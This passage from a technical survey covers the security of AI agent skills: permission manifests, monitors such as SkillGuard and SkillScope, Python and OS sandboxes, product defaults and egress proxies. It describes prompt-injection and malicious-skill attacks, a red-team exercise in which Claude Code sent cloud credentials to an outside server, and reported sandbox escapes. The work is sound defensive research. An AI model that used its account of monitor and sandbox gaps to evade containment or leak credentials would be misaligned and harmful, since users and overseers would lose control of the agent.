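The researchers propose finer constraints, especially lists of permitted domains. These would stop a skill that posts data to an unfamiliar server, such as the altered backup script, but not the email attack, because the forwarded messages go through the same email service as the user's own. Stopping that attack would require a rule about recipients, or a confirmation that shows the user what will be sent and to whom. No permission rule would detect the replaced words unless the monitor could also determine what the user wanted the document to say.

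Pan and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, because the experiment automatically approved every confirmation request, while a real user might deny some. That is reasonable, but the way the manifests were written made SkillGuard look better. Two of the researchers wrote each manifest from the safe version of the skill, before anyone had added an attack. In a real marketplace, the attacker may also write the manifest and can declare the permission to post data.

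It is also unclear how SkillGuard handles a session that uses several skills. It registers each skill's permissions when the skill loads, and checks actions against one policy for the whole session. If that policy pools the permissions, as the paper's description suggests, a hostile instruction in the converter could use an email skill's permissions. The experiments did not cover this. Separating skills is difficult for any monitor, because all their instructions are in the same model's context and a tool call is not labelled with the text that prompted it.

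### Testing an action against the user's request

A manifest is fixed when the author writes it, but what a skill needs depends on the request. *SkillScope* therefore judges each action against the user's prompt. An action *a* is over-privileged under a prompt *p* if

not Authorised(*a*, *p*) or Unnecessary(*a*, *p*).

An action is authorised if the user's request permits that operation on that data, with that destination and those side effects. It is unnecessary if, without it, the skill can still run, do the main work the user asked for, and reach the user's goal. An action must be both authorised and necessary, so even a useful one counts as over-privileged if the user never gave permission for it.

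One real skill in the study tracks periods of focused work. A user might ask for a graph of the past seven days, which requires only local records. The skill also included instructions to collect network settings and command history and to send the report to an outside Telegram account. The user authorised none of this by asking for the graph, and the agent can produce the same graph without it.

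The system that the paper describes works on a skill before the user runs it:

1. It maps the skill's instructions and code as a graph of connected actions.
2. A language model picks out actions that may exceed the skill's purpose.
3. The system generates requests that would lead the agent to those actions.
4. It runs the skill twice for each request, once unchanged and once without the suspect action.
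5. A language model compares the two runs and applies the test.

In a trial on 200 hand-labelled skills, it found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the other 100.

The researchers then applied it to 68,312 skills from two marketplaces and confirmed 6,590 (9.6%) as over-privileged. They checked 300 of those by hand and estimate that about 94% of the positives are correct. The excess access came from the instructions in 5,541 skills and from the code in 1,498, with 449 counted in both. The 9.6% measures excess access rather than malice, since a careless author can write "collect enough context" without meaning harm.

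The system limits an over-privileged skill by rewriting it. It adds a condition to SKILL.md, such as telling the agent to send the report to Telegram only if the user asks. If the excess action is in a script, the system splits the script into separate parts for different tasks. On the 95 skills found in the trial, this reduced the number of cases in which an over-privileged action occurred from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, compared with only 144 when the researchers deleted the actions outright. This difference is good evidence that many of these actions are excessive for one request and necessary for another.

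The conditions added to the rewritten skill are text that the agent's model may or may not follow. No reference monitor enforces them, although the paper's title uses the phrase "least-privilege enforcement". The researchers report that some of the remaining 54 cases occurred because the agent missed a condition among the surrounding instructions. A condition in SKILL.md helps against excess that an author did not intend, but it is much weaker than a refusal by the host against an attacker who can put other text in front of the model.

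Rewriting also affects pinning because the rewritten files have new hashes. A host that checks hashes needs a record of the rewritten version, and each update to the original requires another analysis.

*SkillScope* does not cover behaviour that is absent from the skill's files and does not occur during the test runs, such as behaviour caused by an unknown vulnerability in a package the skill depends on. It leaves these cases to sandboxes, dependency checks, runtime rules and filters on outgoing traffic.

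### Object capabilities and the confinement theorem

Under the designs so far, a program can request any resource, and each request is then allowed or denied. With object capabilities, the remedy in Hardy's paper on the confused deputy, a program cannot request a resource unless it already holds a reference to it. A host that followed this approach would open the converter's output file and its connection to the exchange-rate server, then pass those two references to the script. The script would have no function that opens a file by name, so it could not try to read the login keys.

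Bhardwaj applies the idea to skills. In this model, a capability is a pair (*r*, *ℓ*), where *r* is one of eight types of resource, such as the file system, the network or the shell, and *ℓ* is a level of access. The levels run in order from none through read and write to admin. An action that needs level *ℓ* on resource *r* may go ahead only if the skill has declared *r* at level *ℓ* or higher. When one skill calls another, the second receives at most the capabilities of the first:

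Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent).

In a chain of skills, access can therefore shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow. This would prevent a form of the confused deputy problem in which a weather skill without file access gets it by calling a file-management skill.

Bhardwaj states the confinement result in two parts. Under the static theorem, if an analysis of the skill's files finds no violation, no operation in the skill's code needs a higher level than the skill declared. The proof starts with single operations. For each one, the analysis infers a level at least as high as the operation needs, and if it finds no violation, that level is within the declaration. Sequences, branches and loops combine operations without adding new ones, so the bound holds for the whole program.

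The runtime theorem concerns what happens during execution, and it assumes three things about the environment:

- Programs have no ambient authority.
- Nobody can forge a capability.
- The environment checks every action against the declaration.

Under these assumptions, every action stays within the declared levels. The theorem is correct but gives little reassurance by itself, because the last assumption is very close to the conclusion. It is mainly useful as a specification for whoever builds the sandbox. Bhardwaj's software, SkillFortify, performs only the static analysis, and the paper leaves the runtime part to future work. The underlying threat model also assumes that no program can break out of the sandbox.

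A host can't create an object-capability system just by passing references to an ordinary Python program, because Python's standard library lets any script open a file by name or connect to any address. The host would need a restricted language or an operating-system boundary to remove that ambient authority.

The model is also coarser than Hardy's, because a capability here covers a whole type of resource, while Hardy's reference names one file. The converter would have to declare read access to the network, which covers every server, and even a read can send data out.

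### A fetched payload under each design

The hardest case for any of these designs is a fetched payload, meaning code or instructions that a skill downloads when it runs and that no reviewer has seen. Suppose the converter installs the latest release of its currency library on every run, and a new release steals login keys. Suppose also that a reply from the exchange-rate server contains instructions for the agent. The table's entries are inferences from how each design works, because none of the papers tests this combination.

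| Design | The library that steals keys | Instructions in the server's reply |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Monitor that checks only tool calls | Runs unchecked once the monitor has allowed the script | The monitor refuses tool calls outside the grant |
| SkillGuard | SkillGuard can refuse the installation if the manifest does not allow it, but cannot inspect a release that has yet to arrive | SkillGuard refuses undeclared actions but allows misuse of declared ones |
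| Skill rewritten by *SkillScope* | Outside its scope | The model may follow the reply instead of the added condition |
| Bhardwaj's static analysis | Outside the theorem | Outside the theorem |
| Bhardwaj's runtime design, not yet built | The sandbox refuses to open the keys, if it has no flaws | The sandbox refuses actions above the declared levels, if it can tie them to the skill |

The closest experiment tested the obvious attack on the Word-document skill, an added script designed to download and run outside code. SkillGuard blocked the script because the skill's manifest had no network permission. The converter's manifest has that permission, so SkillGuard would have to detect that the script was installing software as well as fetching a number. This defence therefore works least well for skills that need the internet.

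Bhardwaj's static theorem covers only the operations that the analyser extracts from a skill's files. It does not cover commands that a script assembles while running, or addresses that the script reads from a file. Bhardwaj acknowledges that skills which fetch payloads after inspection evade a purely static approach.

Of the two designs that can stop the theft of the keys, SkillGuard may block the library's installation if its second agent notices it. The runtime design lets the library run but gives it nothing to steal. The runtime design is more dependable because it doesn't depend on recognising the payload as harmful, and it is close to what an operating-system sandbox provides today.

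An operating-system sandbox cannot replace the monitor, though. It can detect that a process is opening a file or contacting a server, but not why. If the user has allowed the email service, the sandbox treats replying to a colleague and forwarding the whole inbox as the same kind of connection. A monitor on tool calls can at least detect that the agent is about to send 2,000 messages, and can then ask the user to confirm.

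grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, a post by a company that sells an operating-system monitor for agents, describes a similar gap in its own product. When Claude runs a skill, grith's software sees the actions of the Claude session and cannot tell which skill caused them. It can therefore apply one policy to the session but not a narrower one to the converter.

### Approval prompts and habituation

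Monitors that ask the user for approval depend on the user's attention, which declines as prompts repeat. A person who has approved 40 harmless commands in an afternoon is unlikely to read the next one closely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls this approval fatigue and warns that users may stop paying attention to what they approve.

Claude Code's sandbox replaces many permission prompts with a fixed set of permitted folders and servers, and notifies the user when a command tries to reach anything outside it. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

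The figure measures interruptions, not security. Anthropic does not say how many people or sessions it covers, and its engineers' work may not resemble other people's. Still, the reasoning behind the change is sound, because the remaining prompts concern actions outside the boundary, and each deserves more attention than a prompt about listing a folder's files.

An agent that follows a hostile instruction inside the sandbox can still damage files in the working folder or misuse a server the user has approved. Anthropic therefore overstates the protection when it describes a successful prompt injection there as "fully isolated".

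Habituation also weakens the argument that SkillGuard's results are a lower bound. A user who approves everything behaves like the experiment's automatic approval, so the measured rates may be about right for such users. A prompt like "Allow this skill to post to the web?" gives the user almost no information on which to base a decision. Naming the file and the recipient would help, because the user could then judge the request in a few seconds.

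Updates raise the opposite problem, because they can extend a skill's access without a prompt. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), tools that update skills commonly reinstall each one without asking again, even if the new version declares more capabilities. A minor release can therefore add a password or access key to the skill's requirements without a new approval. A prompt is worth the interruption in this case, since it would appear only when a new version declares more capabilities.

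### OWASP's advice on manifests

OWASP ranks over-privileged skills third in its list of ten risks and rates them as high in severity. The list was at version 0.5 in June 2026, so its details may change. Its main recommendations on permissions are:

- Registries and hosts should reject a skill that has no manifest covering files, network, shell and tools.
- Hosts should enforce the manifest while the skill runs.
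- Network permissions should name domains instead of simply switching the network on or off.
- Each skill should have its own credentials with limited scope, in place of keys that the whole agent shares.
- Someone should review any request to write to the files that hold an agent's standing instructions and memory.
- Testers should compare the manifest with what the skill does in a sandbox.

Withholding credentials is one of the most valuable items on the list because it protects the user even when the monitor fails. If the converter never receives the key to the user's cloud account, a mistake in the rules can't leak it.

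OWASP does not always follow its own advice. In the same document, an example of a "secure" skill for OpenClaw requests `filesystem:read` and `network:outbound` without naming a folder or a domain. OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices*, however, contrasts an over-privileged skill that requests full system access and the whole network with one that requests a single documents folder and a single server.

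### Proposals for permission fields in the skills standard

The Agent Skills specification has no field that limits which files a script may read or which servers it may contact. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes a common manifest to fill this gap. It aims partly to preserve a skill's permissions when someone moves the skill to another host, since a host may silently ignore fields it doesn't recognise.

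In the proposed manifest format, an author lists the exact paths a skill may read and write, the domains it may contact, the agent tools it may call, and whether it may use a shell. All other network traffic is refused by default, as are changes to the agent's standing instructions. The manifest also contains a signature, a hash of the package and a risk level.

The proposal's example shows that such fields are hard to get right. It sets shell access to false but requires two command-line programs, `jq` and `curl`, without explaining how the agent would run them. It also has no permission for a language runtime, so it is unclear what a skill that needs Python should declare. The risk level is also a weak point, since an attacker can label a destructive skill as safe, as OWASP warns elsewhere.

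grith sketches a different set of fields, which covers files, processes, network destinations and secrets. Its post is most useful on how a host should interpret them. A manifest should only request access, and the host should grant the part of the request that the user's own policy also permits. Any program that an allowed program starts should be under the same limits, or permission to run Python would become a way around all the others.

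That rule answers the most obvious objection to permission fields, which is that a dishonest author will lie. Let *M* be the actions that the manifest requests and *P* the actions that the user's policy permits. The skill receives

*G* = *M* ∩ *P*.

The grant *G* never exceeds *P*, whatever the author writes in the manifest *M*, so a manifest can only reduce a skill's access. A dishonest author who asks for everything receives all of *P*, which the skill would have had without a manifest. If *P* allows the whole project folder and 20 servers, but a converter's manifest requests only one output file and one server, the converter gets only those, even if a later release of its currency library is malicious.

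Enforced fields would also give skill authors feedback they lack today, because a missing permission would break the skill the first time someone tested it. grith adds that an author could make a release fail automatically if the skill's observed behaviour grows without a matching change to the manifest.

However, enforcement gives skill authors a reason to request broad permissions, since a broad request won't break their skill. Some would probably ask for more than they need, as many Android developers did, and users tired of prompts would probably accept. Registries could compare each request with the permissions the skill uses in a test run, though one run would miss much of what a skill can do.

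A manifest also cannot specify what the user wants from a particular request. Fields in the standard would set an upper limit on the skill's permissions, but a host would still need to grant narrower permissions for the task or ask the user a well-chosen question.

The more serious risk is that hosts adopt the fields without enforcing them. The `allowed-tools` field already restricts tools on some hosts and only removes prompts on others. A `network` field with the same variation would be worse than none, because users would believe a limit existed. A standard could avoid this by requiring hosts that can't enforce a permission field to refuse the skill, or at least warn the user before running it. That would slow adoption, since every host would need to sandbox scripts before it could claim to support the field.

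## Isolating the Python runtime from the rest of the computer

A monitor on tool calls can block a script from starting, but once the script is running, it can open files and start other programs without going through the host application. Limiting a running script requires a boundary around its process. Developers first tried to build this boundary inside Python, but after several failures, most now rely on the operating system, a container or a virtual machine.

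### Why Python can't confine its own code

Python once included two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003) that both had serious security problems and that the project lacked the resources to fix them. The next releases disabled both modules.

In 2010, the developer Victor Stinner released pysandbox, which ran trusted and untrusted code in the same interpreter and hid dangerous functions from the untrusted code. Testers kept finding other routes to those functions, including two in less than a day during a 2013 security challenge. After three years of work, Stinner announced in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013) that he was giving up on the design.

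A single bug anywhere in the interpreter could defeat pysandbox, and the core of Python 3.4 had more than 126,000 lines of C. Many of the fixes also made the sandbox less useful by removing ordinary features. Eventually a program inside it could not even delete a dictionary entry. Stinner concluded that a secure sandbox has to enclose the whole Python process from outside.

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a Python design document, explains why such attempts fail. Python itself depends on the functions that a sandbox must withhold from untrusted code. For example, Python turns text into runnable code whenever it imports a module from source, so removing that ability would break imports.

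Coghlan recalls in *Reviving restricted mode?* that when Python's maintainers removed rexec and Bastion, they thought sandboxing was already hard for operating systems and did not want to attempt the harder task of sandboxing code inside a process. Coghlan adds that blocking everything is relatively easy but not very useful. Allowing only some activities is difficult because a program can often use one kind of access to gain another. The currency converter needs this more difficult kind of sandbox because it has to contact one server and write one file.

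### What audit hooks can and can't do

Python 3.8 introduced audit hooks, which Dower proposed in PEP 578. An audit hook is a function that Python calls when a program does something sensitive, such as opening a file, importing a module or connecting to a server. Python passes it the name of the event and details such as the file's path. The hook can log the event, stop the operation by raising an error, or end the process.

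If a compromised release of the converter's currency library tried to open a file of login keys, the hook would receive the path before the file opened and could block the attempt. The hook resembles a reference monitor, but it runs in the same process as the code it monitors, so that code may be able to tamper with it.

Dower's statement that hooks cannot be removed holds for Python's official functions, but not for code that can alter the process's memory. A later change to the manual, Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from within Python. Developers who need a hook for security should at least add it from C before Python starts and remove every module that allows arbitrary changes to memory. Even then, a hook covers only its own process, so it can report that a script started another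 program but not what that program did.

Hooks are more useful when a script isn't written to evade them, since a clean log from one that is proves very little. In a permission audit, they can list the files and servers a script uses and trace each action to the part of the program responsible, which a network monitor often can't do.

### Runtimes that start with no access

PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, has a sandbox that avoids pysandbox's main weakness. The untrusted program runs in a subprocess that can't perform input or output by itself. It sends each request to an outer process, which can allow, refuse or reinterpret it. According to PyPy's documentation, an attacker can run any code in the subprocess but gets only the input and output that the outer process controls.

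Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, also gives scripts no access by default. JavaScript itself has no functions for opening files or connections, so a script has to get them from the runtime. Deno blocks this access unless the user grants it with a flag. A user could run a converter written for Deno with `--allow-net` limited to the exchange-rate server and `--allow-write` limited to the output file.

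Deno's flags leave two gaps that matter for skills. If the user lets a script start other programs, those programs run outside Deno's limits. Deno also lets scripts import code from several well-known hosts without general network permission, so a script can still load malicious code, although that code runs under the script's limits.

Python can get similar protection from WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that browsers and other runtimes can run. A WebAssembly program has its own memory and can call only the functions that the runtime supplies. Developers can compile the Python interpreter to this format, and a Python script can then open files only if the runtime provides a way to do so. Under WASI, a standard set of such functions, the runtime gives the program access to folders that the runtime has already opened, which is close to the object capabilities that Hardy's compiler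 lacked.

The main drawback of WebAssembly is limited compatibility. Python packages with parts written in C need a special build, and scripts usually can't start other programs, so a skill that relies on command-line tools probably couldn't run this way. Pyodide, the best-known build of Python for WebAssembly, runs three to five times slower than ordinary Python by its developers' estimate, though this would hardly affect a script that multiplies two numbers. Pyodide also lets Python code call JavaScript in the surrounding program, so the protection depends on what that program exposes.

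### Boundaries outside the runtime

Most skills are written for ordinary Python, so agent products generally sandbox the runtime from the outside. The usual sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the computer's kernel a script can still reach.

| Boundary | What the script shares with the computer | What a hostile script would have to defeat |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and every file and service the policy leaves open | The policy, or the kernel |
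| Container | The kernel, and any folders the user mounts | The container's configuration, or the kernel |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel's interface, and any mounted folders | gVisor, and usually the kernel as well |
| Small virtual machine | The processor, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any mounted folders | Usually the virtual machine's own kernel, then the software that runs it |

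The two ClawHub skills from February 2026 did not need a kernel flaw, so any of these boundaries could have stopped the thefts. All of each skill's code would have had to run inside the boundary, and the boundary's policy would have had to hide the user's passwords and keys. A carefully configured process sandbox is therefore a large improvement for a personal computer, but a virtual machine makes more sense for unattended work or for code that the user has reason to distrust.

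### Process sandboxes on Linux and macOS

In a process sandbox, the script runs as an ordinary process, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. Linux has three widely used tools for this:

- bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, containing only the folders that the policy includes. It can also cut the process off from the network.
- seccomp filters system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. It can block a whole type of request, but it can't check file paths.
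- Landlock lets a program give up access to folders before it starts untrusted code, without needing administrator rights. Newer versions can also restrict TCP connections by port number, but not by domain name.

On macOS, a built-in framework called Seatbelt applies a written profile that can cover both files and network connections. Apple has deprecated Seatbelt's command-line tool, but Codex still uses it.

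Child processes inherit these limits, so if a sandboxed Python script starts a package installer, the installer runs under the same limits and can't remove them. A rule against `curl` can't provide this protection.

Process sandboxes start quickly because they don't boot another operating system. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the overhead in Claude Code as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Compatibility causes more trouble than speed. Anthropic lists Docker and the file-watching tool watchman as incompatible with the sandbox, and warns that on macOS some command-line programs can't verify encrypted connections inside it.

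Installing a sandbox can also require an exception to another protection. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict a kernel feature to make kernel flaws harder to exploit, but bubblewrap needs that feature. Anthropic explains how to exempt only bubblewrap, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program. Exempting only bubblewrap is better because the restriction still applies to other programs.

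### Containers and gVisor

A container runs a program with its own files and libraries on the computer's existing kernel. Its home directory starts without the user's documents or keys, so a script has none to steal unless someone mounts them or passes them in. A process sandbox often leaves the existing disk readable until the user hides parts of it. Once its image is on the disk, a container usually starts within about a second, and most Python packages run in it unchanged.

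A container's configuration can undo its protection. Docker warns that mounting its control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands, exposes the Docker service on the user's computer. Running a process sandbox inside a container can also be difficult, because the container may lack the privileges the sandbox needs. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for such containers, but Anthropic recommends it only when the container already provides enough isolation.

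gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel between a container and the real one. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the script's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A flaw in a rarely used part of Linux is therefore usually out of the script's reach.

The extra layer slows programs down. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing files on an external file system took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked file access, so the file figure is out of date. Programs that open many small files are still the most likely to slow down, and Python opens many when it imports a large package. Some programs don't run at all because gVisor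 doesn't support every Linux system call.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic describes virtual machines as the strongest separation available for Claude Code. A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, which helps it start faster and gives a hostile program less to attack.

*Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reported that Amazon's microVM software could start application code in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of extra memory per machine. Setting up a full agent environment takes longer. Docker advertises that its microVM sandboxes for coding agents start "in seconds" but gives no exact figure. A delay of a few seconds is small for a task that takes several minutes, but it would be noticeable for a single currency conversion.

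A virtual machine doesn't protect the folders it shares with the computer. Docker's agent tool mounts the current working directory inside the virtual machine. If that folder is writable, a malicious script can change the user's project without escaping the virtual machine. Anthropic warns that any environment with network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

### Claude Code's sandbox defaults

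Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a skill's Python script normally runs with the user's full access. Users can turn the sandbox on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (the Linux environment inside Windows). On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

With the sandbox on, Anthropic gives these defaults for shell commands and everything they start:

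- They can write to the working directory, a temporary directory for the user, and any directories the user has added to the session.
- They can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials.
- They can't connect to a new domain without approval.

A sandboxed script can't alter a document elsewhere in the user's home directory, but by default it can read the document and copy its contents into a file in the working directory. The default allows broad read access for compatibility, since programs need to read libraries and settings from many places, but it gives little protection against data theft.

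Sandboxed commands can read but not change some files in the working directory, including Claude Code's settings, the project skills folder and the shell's startup files. This prevents a script from granting itself permissions for a later session. It also supports pinning, because a fetched payload running in the sandbox can't rewrite those skills.

The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file and web tools, hooks, or local MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other tools and data). Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A plugin can include them alongside a skill, so a user who sandboxes the skill's scripts may still run unsandboxed code from the same author.

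Shell commands can also end up outside the sandbox in three ways:

| Why the command runs unsandboxed | How to prevent it |
| :- | :- |
| The sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing | Set `failIfUnavailable` to true, so that Claude Code exits instead |
| A command fails in the sandbox, and Claude retries it outside | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false |
| The command matches the user's list of exclusions | Keep the list short, and never exclude Python in general |

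In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before retrying a command outside the sandbox, unless an existing allow rule matches the command. Excluding Python from the sandbox would be particularly bad, because the agent could write a script in the working directory and then run it with the user's full access.

A user can test the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in a location that the policy forbids. Trying to create the file from Claude Code's own shell prompt is not a valid test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

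To limit everything in a session, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a boundary, such as a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime, which Anthropic describes as a beta research preview, applies the same operating-system limits to a whole process. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files once at launch, so the list may not include files the session creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to review new files after an unattended run.

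### How Codex, OpenClaw and the Claude API compare

The table shows the default limits for a script in each product. For Claude Code and OpenClaw, the rows on writing, reading and the network apply only after the user turns on the sandbox.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | OpenClaw | Claude API |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| On by default | No | Yes | No | Always on |
| Boundary | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Seatbelt, bubblewrap with seccomp, or a Windows sandbox | Docker container | Container on Anthropic's servers |
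| Writing | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories | The sandbox's own workspace and temporary directories | The container's workspace |
| Reading | Almost the whole computer | More than the workspace, unless the user denies paths | Files inside the container | The container's workspace |
| Network | New domains need approval | Off | Off | Off |

Codex has the safer defaults of the two coding agents. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network. OpenAI lists no approval for reading files outside the workspace, so users should hide their credentials from Codex too, which they can do with a permission profile that makes chosen files unreadable.

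Codex also keeps the `.git` folder and its own configuration folders read-only inside the workspace. OpenAI built its own sandbox for native Windows because Windows did not provide a suitable one.

OpenClaw's sandbox mode is `off` by default, according to its packaged documentation and a comment in *Configuration*. However, the example on the same line as that comment sets the mode to `non-main`. Copying the example would give a new user some protection, but someone who only reads it could wrongly assume that the protection is already there.

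Once a user turns it on, OpenClaw's sandbox is fairly strict. The container has no network, its system files are read-only, and its processes don't run as an administrator. OpenClaw also keeps the agent's normal workspace out of the container unless the user mounts it. By default, though, each agent has a single container, so the agent's skills can read and change each other's files there. A separate container for each session would reduce this risk.

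Skills on the Claude API always run in a container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* specifies Python 3.11, one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space. The container has no internet access, so a developer running the currency converter there would have to fetch the exchange rate separately and include it in the request.

This hosted environment protects the user's computer very well, because none of the user's files are there unless someone uploads them. Its internal isolation is harder to judge. Anthropic describes a container fully isolated from other containers, but its platform documentation also refers to a virtual machine. Anthropic doesn't name the isolation technology in either description, so a customer can't tell whether a hostile script would run on a shared kernel.

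Each API request gets a new container unless the developer reuses an old one, which is possible for 30 days. A reused container keeps its files and, in newer versions of the tool, can keep the state of the Python interpreter. Anything harmful a skill leaves behind could affect the next task, so unrelated tasks should have separate containers.

Developers can also give Claude a shell on their own computer alongside the hosted container. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes confuses the two and recommends explaining the difference in the instructions. For an untrusted skill, removing the local shell is safer, because a script meant for the hosted container might otherwise run on the developer's computer.

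Network access for skills on claude.ai depends on user and administrator settings, according to Anthropic's platform documentation. A skill that is harmless on the API may therefore be able to make outbound connections on claude.ai.

### A filesystem policy for the currency converter

To run the converter in Claude Code on a Mac or Linux computer, a user first creates an empty folder for conversions and starts the session in it. Sandboxed commands can then write only to that folder, the temporary directory, and any directories the user adds.

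Next, the user hides the home directory. The following settings, which extend an example in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, go in the new folder's `.claude/settings.json` file:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": [".", "~/.claude/skills/currency-converter"]
    }
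  }
}
```

When two read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies, so the home directory is unreadable except for the conversion folder and the skill's own files. The `.` in `allowRead` refers to the conversion folder because the settings file is stored there. In the user's personal settings, it would refer to Claude Code's configuration folder.

| Resource | With the default sandbox | With this policy |
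| :- | :- | :- |
| Conversion folder | Read and write | Read and write |
| The skill's own files | Read | Read |
| Documents and login keys in the home directory | Read | No access |
| System files and libraries | Read | Read |
| Secrets in environment variables | Visible | Still visible |

The policy may also need an exception for the Python interpreter, because some tools install it in the home directory and the script can't start if the sandbox hides it. The user should then allow only the interpreter's folder, not the whole home directory.

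The user can add a permission rule that denies reading a sensitive folder. The rule covers both Claude's file-reading tool and shell commands, because Claude Code also applies its paths to the sandbox. Covering the file-reading tool matters when a skill's instructions, rather than its script, lead the agent to a private file.

The write limit is slightly broader than the converter's manifest, which allowed one output file. The difference hardly matters in an otherwise empty folder, because the worst the script could do to the user's files there is damage an old conversion.

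### Keeping credentials out of reading range

Reading a credential can do more lasting damage than overwriting a file. A user can restore a damaged document from a backup, but a stolen key works from any computer until someone revokes it, even after the sandbox is deleted.

Network limits alone can't protect a key that the script can read, because the script could send it out over the converter's one permitted connection. The script could also print the key into the conversation, which goes to the model provider, and the agent could then pass it to a tool outside the sandbox. Hiding the key from the script at the start prevents these leaks.

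Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to name each file and environment variable in the `sandbox.credentials` setting. An entry in `deny` mode blocks sandboxed commands from reading the file, or removes the variable before each command runs. Any settings file that the session loads can add such an entry, but none can remove an entry that another file added.

Some skills do need a credential. If the exchange-rate service required an access key, the user could choose `mask` mode, which gives the script a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to servers the user has chosen. A poisoned currency library could then steal only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. It could still misuse the service while the script is running, because the proxy would add the real key to its requests.

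Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, masking doesn't work for files, so Claude Code blocks them instead. Users can mask just part of a file by supplying a search pattern, but if the pattern matches nothing on Linux, Claude Code leaves the whole file readable by default. Anthropic recommends `deny` for a secret that the pattern might miss.

Cloud versions of these products keep some credentials outside the sandbox automatically. According to Anthropic, Git in Claude Code on the web uses a restricted credential inside the sandbox, and a service outside checks each operation, for example that it changes only the permitted branch, before adding the real token. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud service makes configured secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts work. Codex's method is simpler, but it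 doesn't suit a skill that needs a secret during the task.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandboxed script can affect the rest of the computer through the files it leaves behind. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July report from Pillar Security, describes seven boundary failures across the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases, trusted software outside the sandbox acted on files the agent had written inside it.

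Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven problems as fixed. OpenAI paid a bounty for one that it rated high severity. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the problems hard to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* cites a Neowin report that Google did not patch the Antigravity problems.

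Google reasoned that an attacker would first have to deceive a user, for example by persuading them to trust a malicious repository. That is less reassuring for people who use skills, since they regularly install folders written by strangers. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of hand-off between programs, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the vendors' fixes support its findings.

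Defenses need to account for the programs that will use a file after it leaves the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues recommend treating project settings as sensitive if they can trigger code, requiring approval before an agent changes them, and running helper programs under the same limits as the agent. Claude Code and Codex follow part of this advice by making some files read-only. But lists of protected files are inherently incomplete, because developers have to anticipate every program that might act on a project file.

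A separate output folder is more dependable when the task allows it. The converter's folder is not a software project, and the user needs only a number from it, so no other program needs to run anything there. It is still safer not to open the folder in a code editor that starts tools automatically.

Coding skills are harder to contain because the user intends to run what they produce. The user can review every changed file, including hidden ones, before opening the project outside the sandbox. Running the editor's tools and the tests in the same container as the agent is less work and keeps a mistake in the review from immediately exposing the rest of the computer.

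## Restricting which servers a skill can reach

The filesystem policy hides the user's documents from the currency converter, but the converter's script still has to contact an exchange-rate server. An egress proxy can allow that connection without giving the script access to the rest of the internet. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that receives outgoing connections and forwards only the permitted ones.

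Network limits still work when the model's judgement fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

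Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, reached a similar conclusion with a small open model. Hidden instructions made the agent send data out in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Network controls such as domain allowlists worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. There is little research on this subject, though. The literature review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) has only one paper in its category for network egress control, so most of what is known comes from companies describing their own products.

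### How a request passes through the proxy

When the converter's script asks for today's rate in Claude Code's sandbox, the request goes through these steps:

1. Python's standard web functions read environment variables that contain the proxy's address.
2. The script connects to the proxy and names the server it wants.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with the user's allowed and denied domains.
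4. If the hostname is allowed, the proxy looks up its network address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses.
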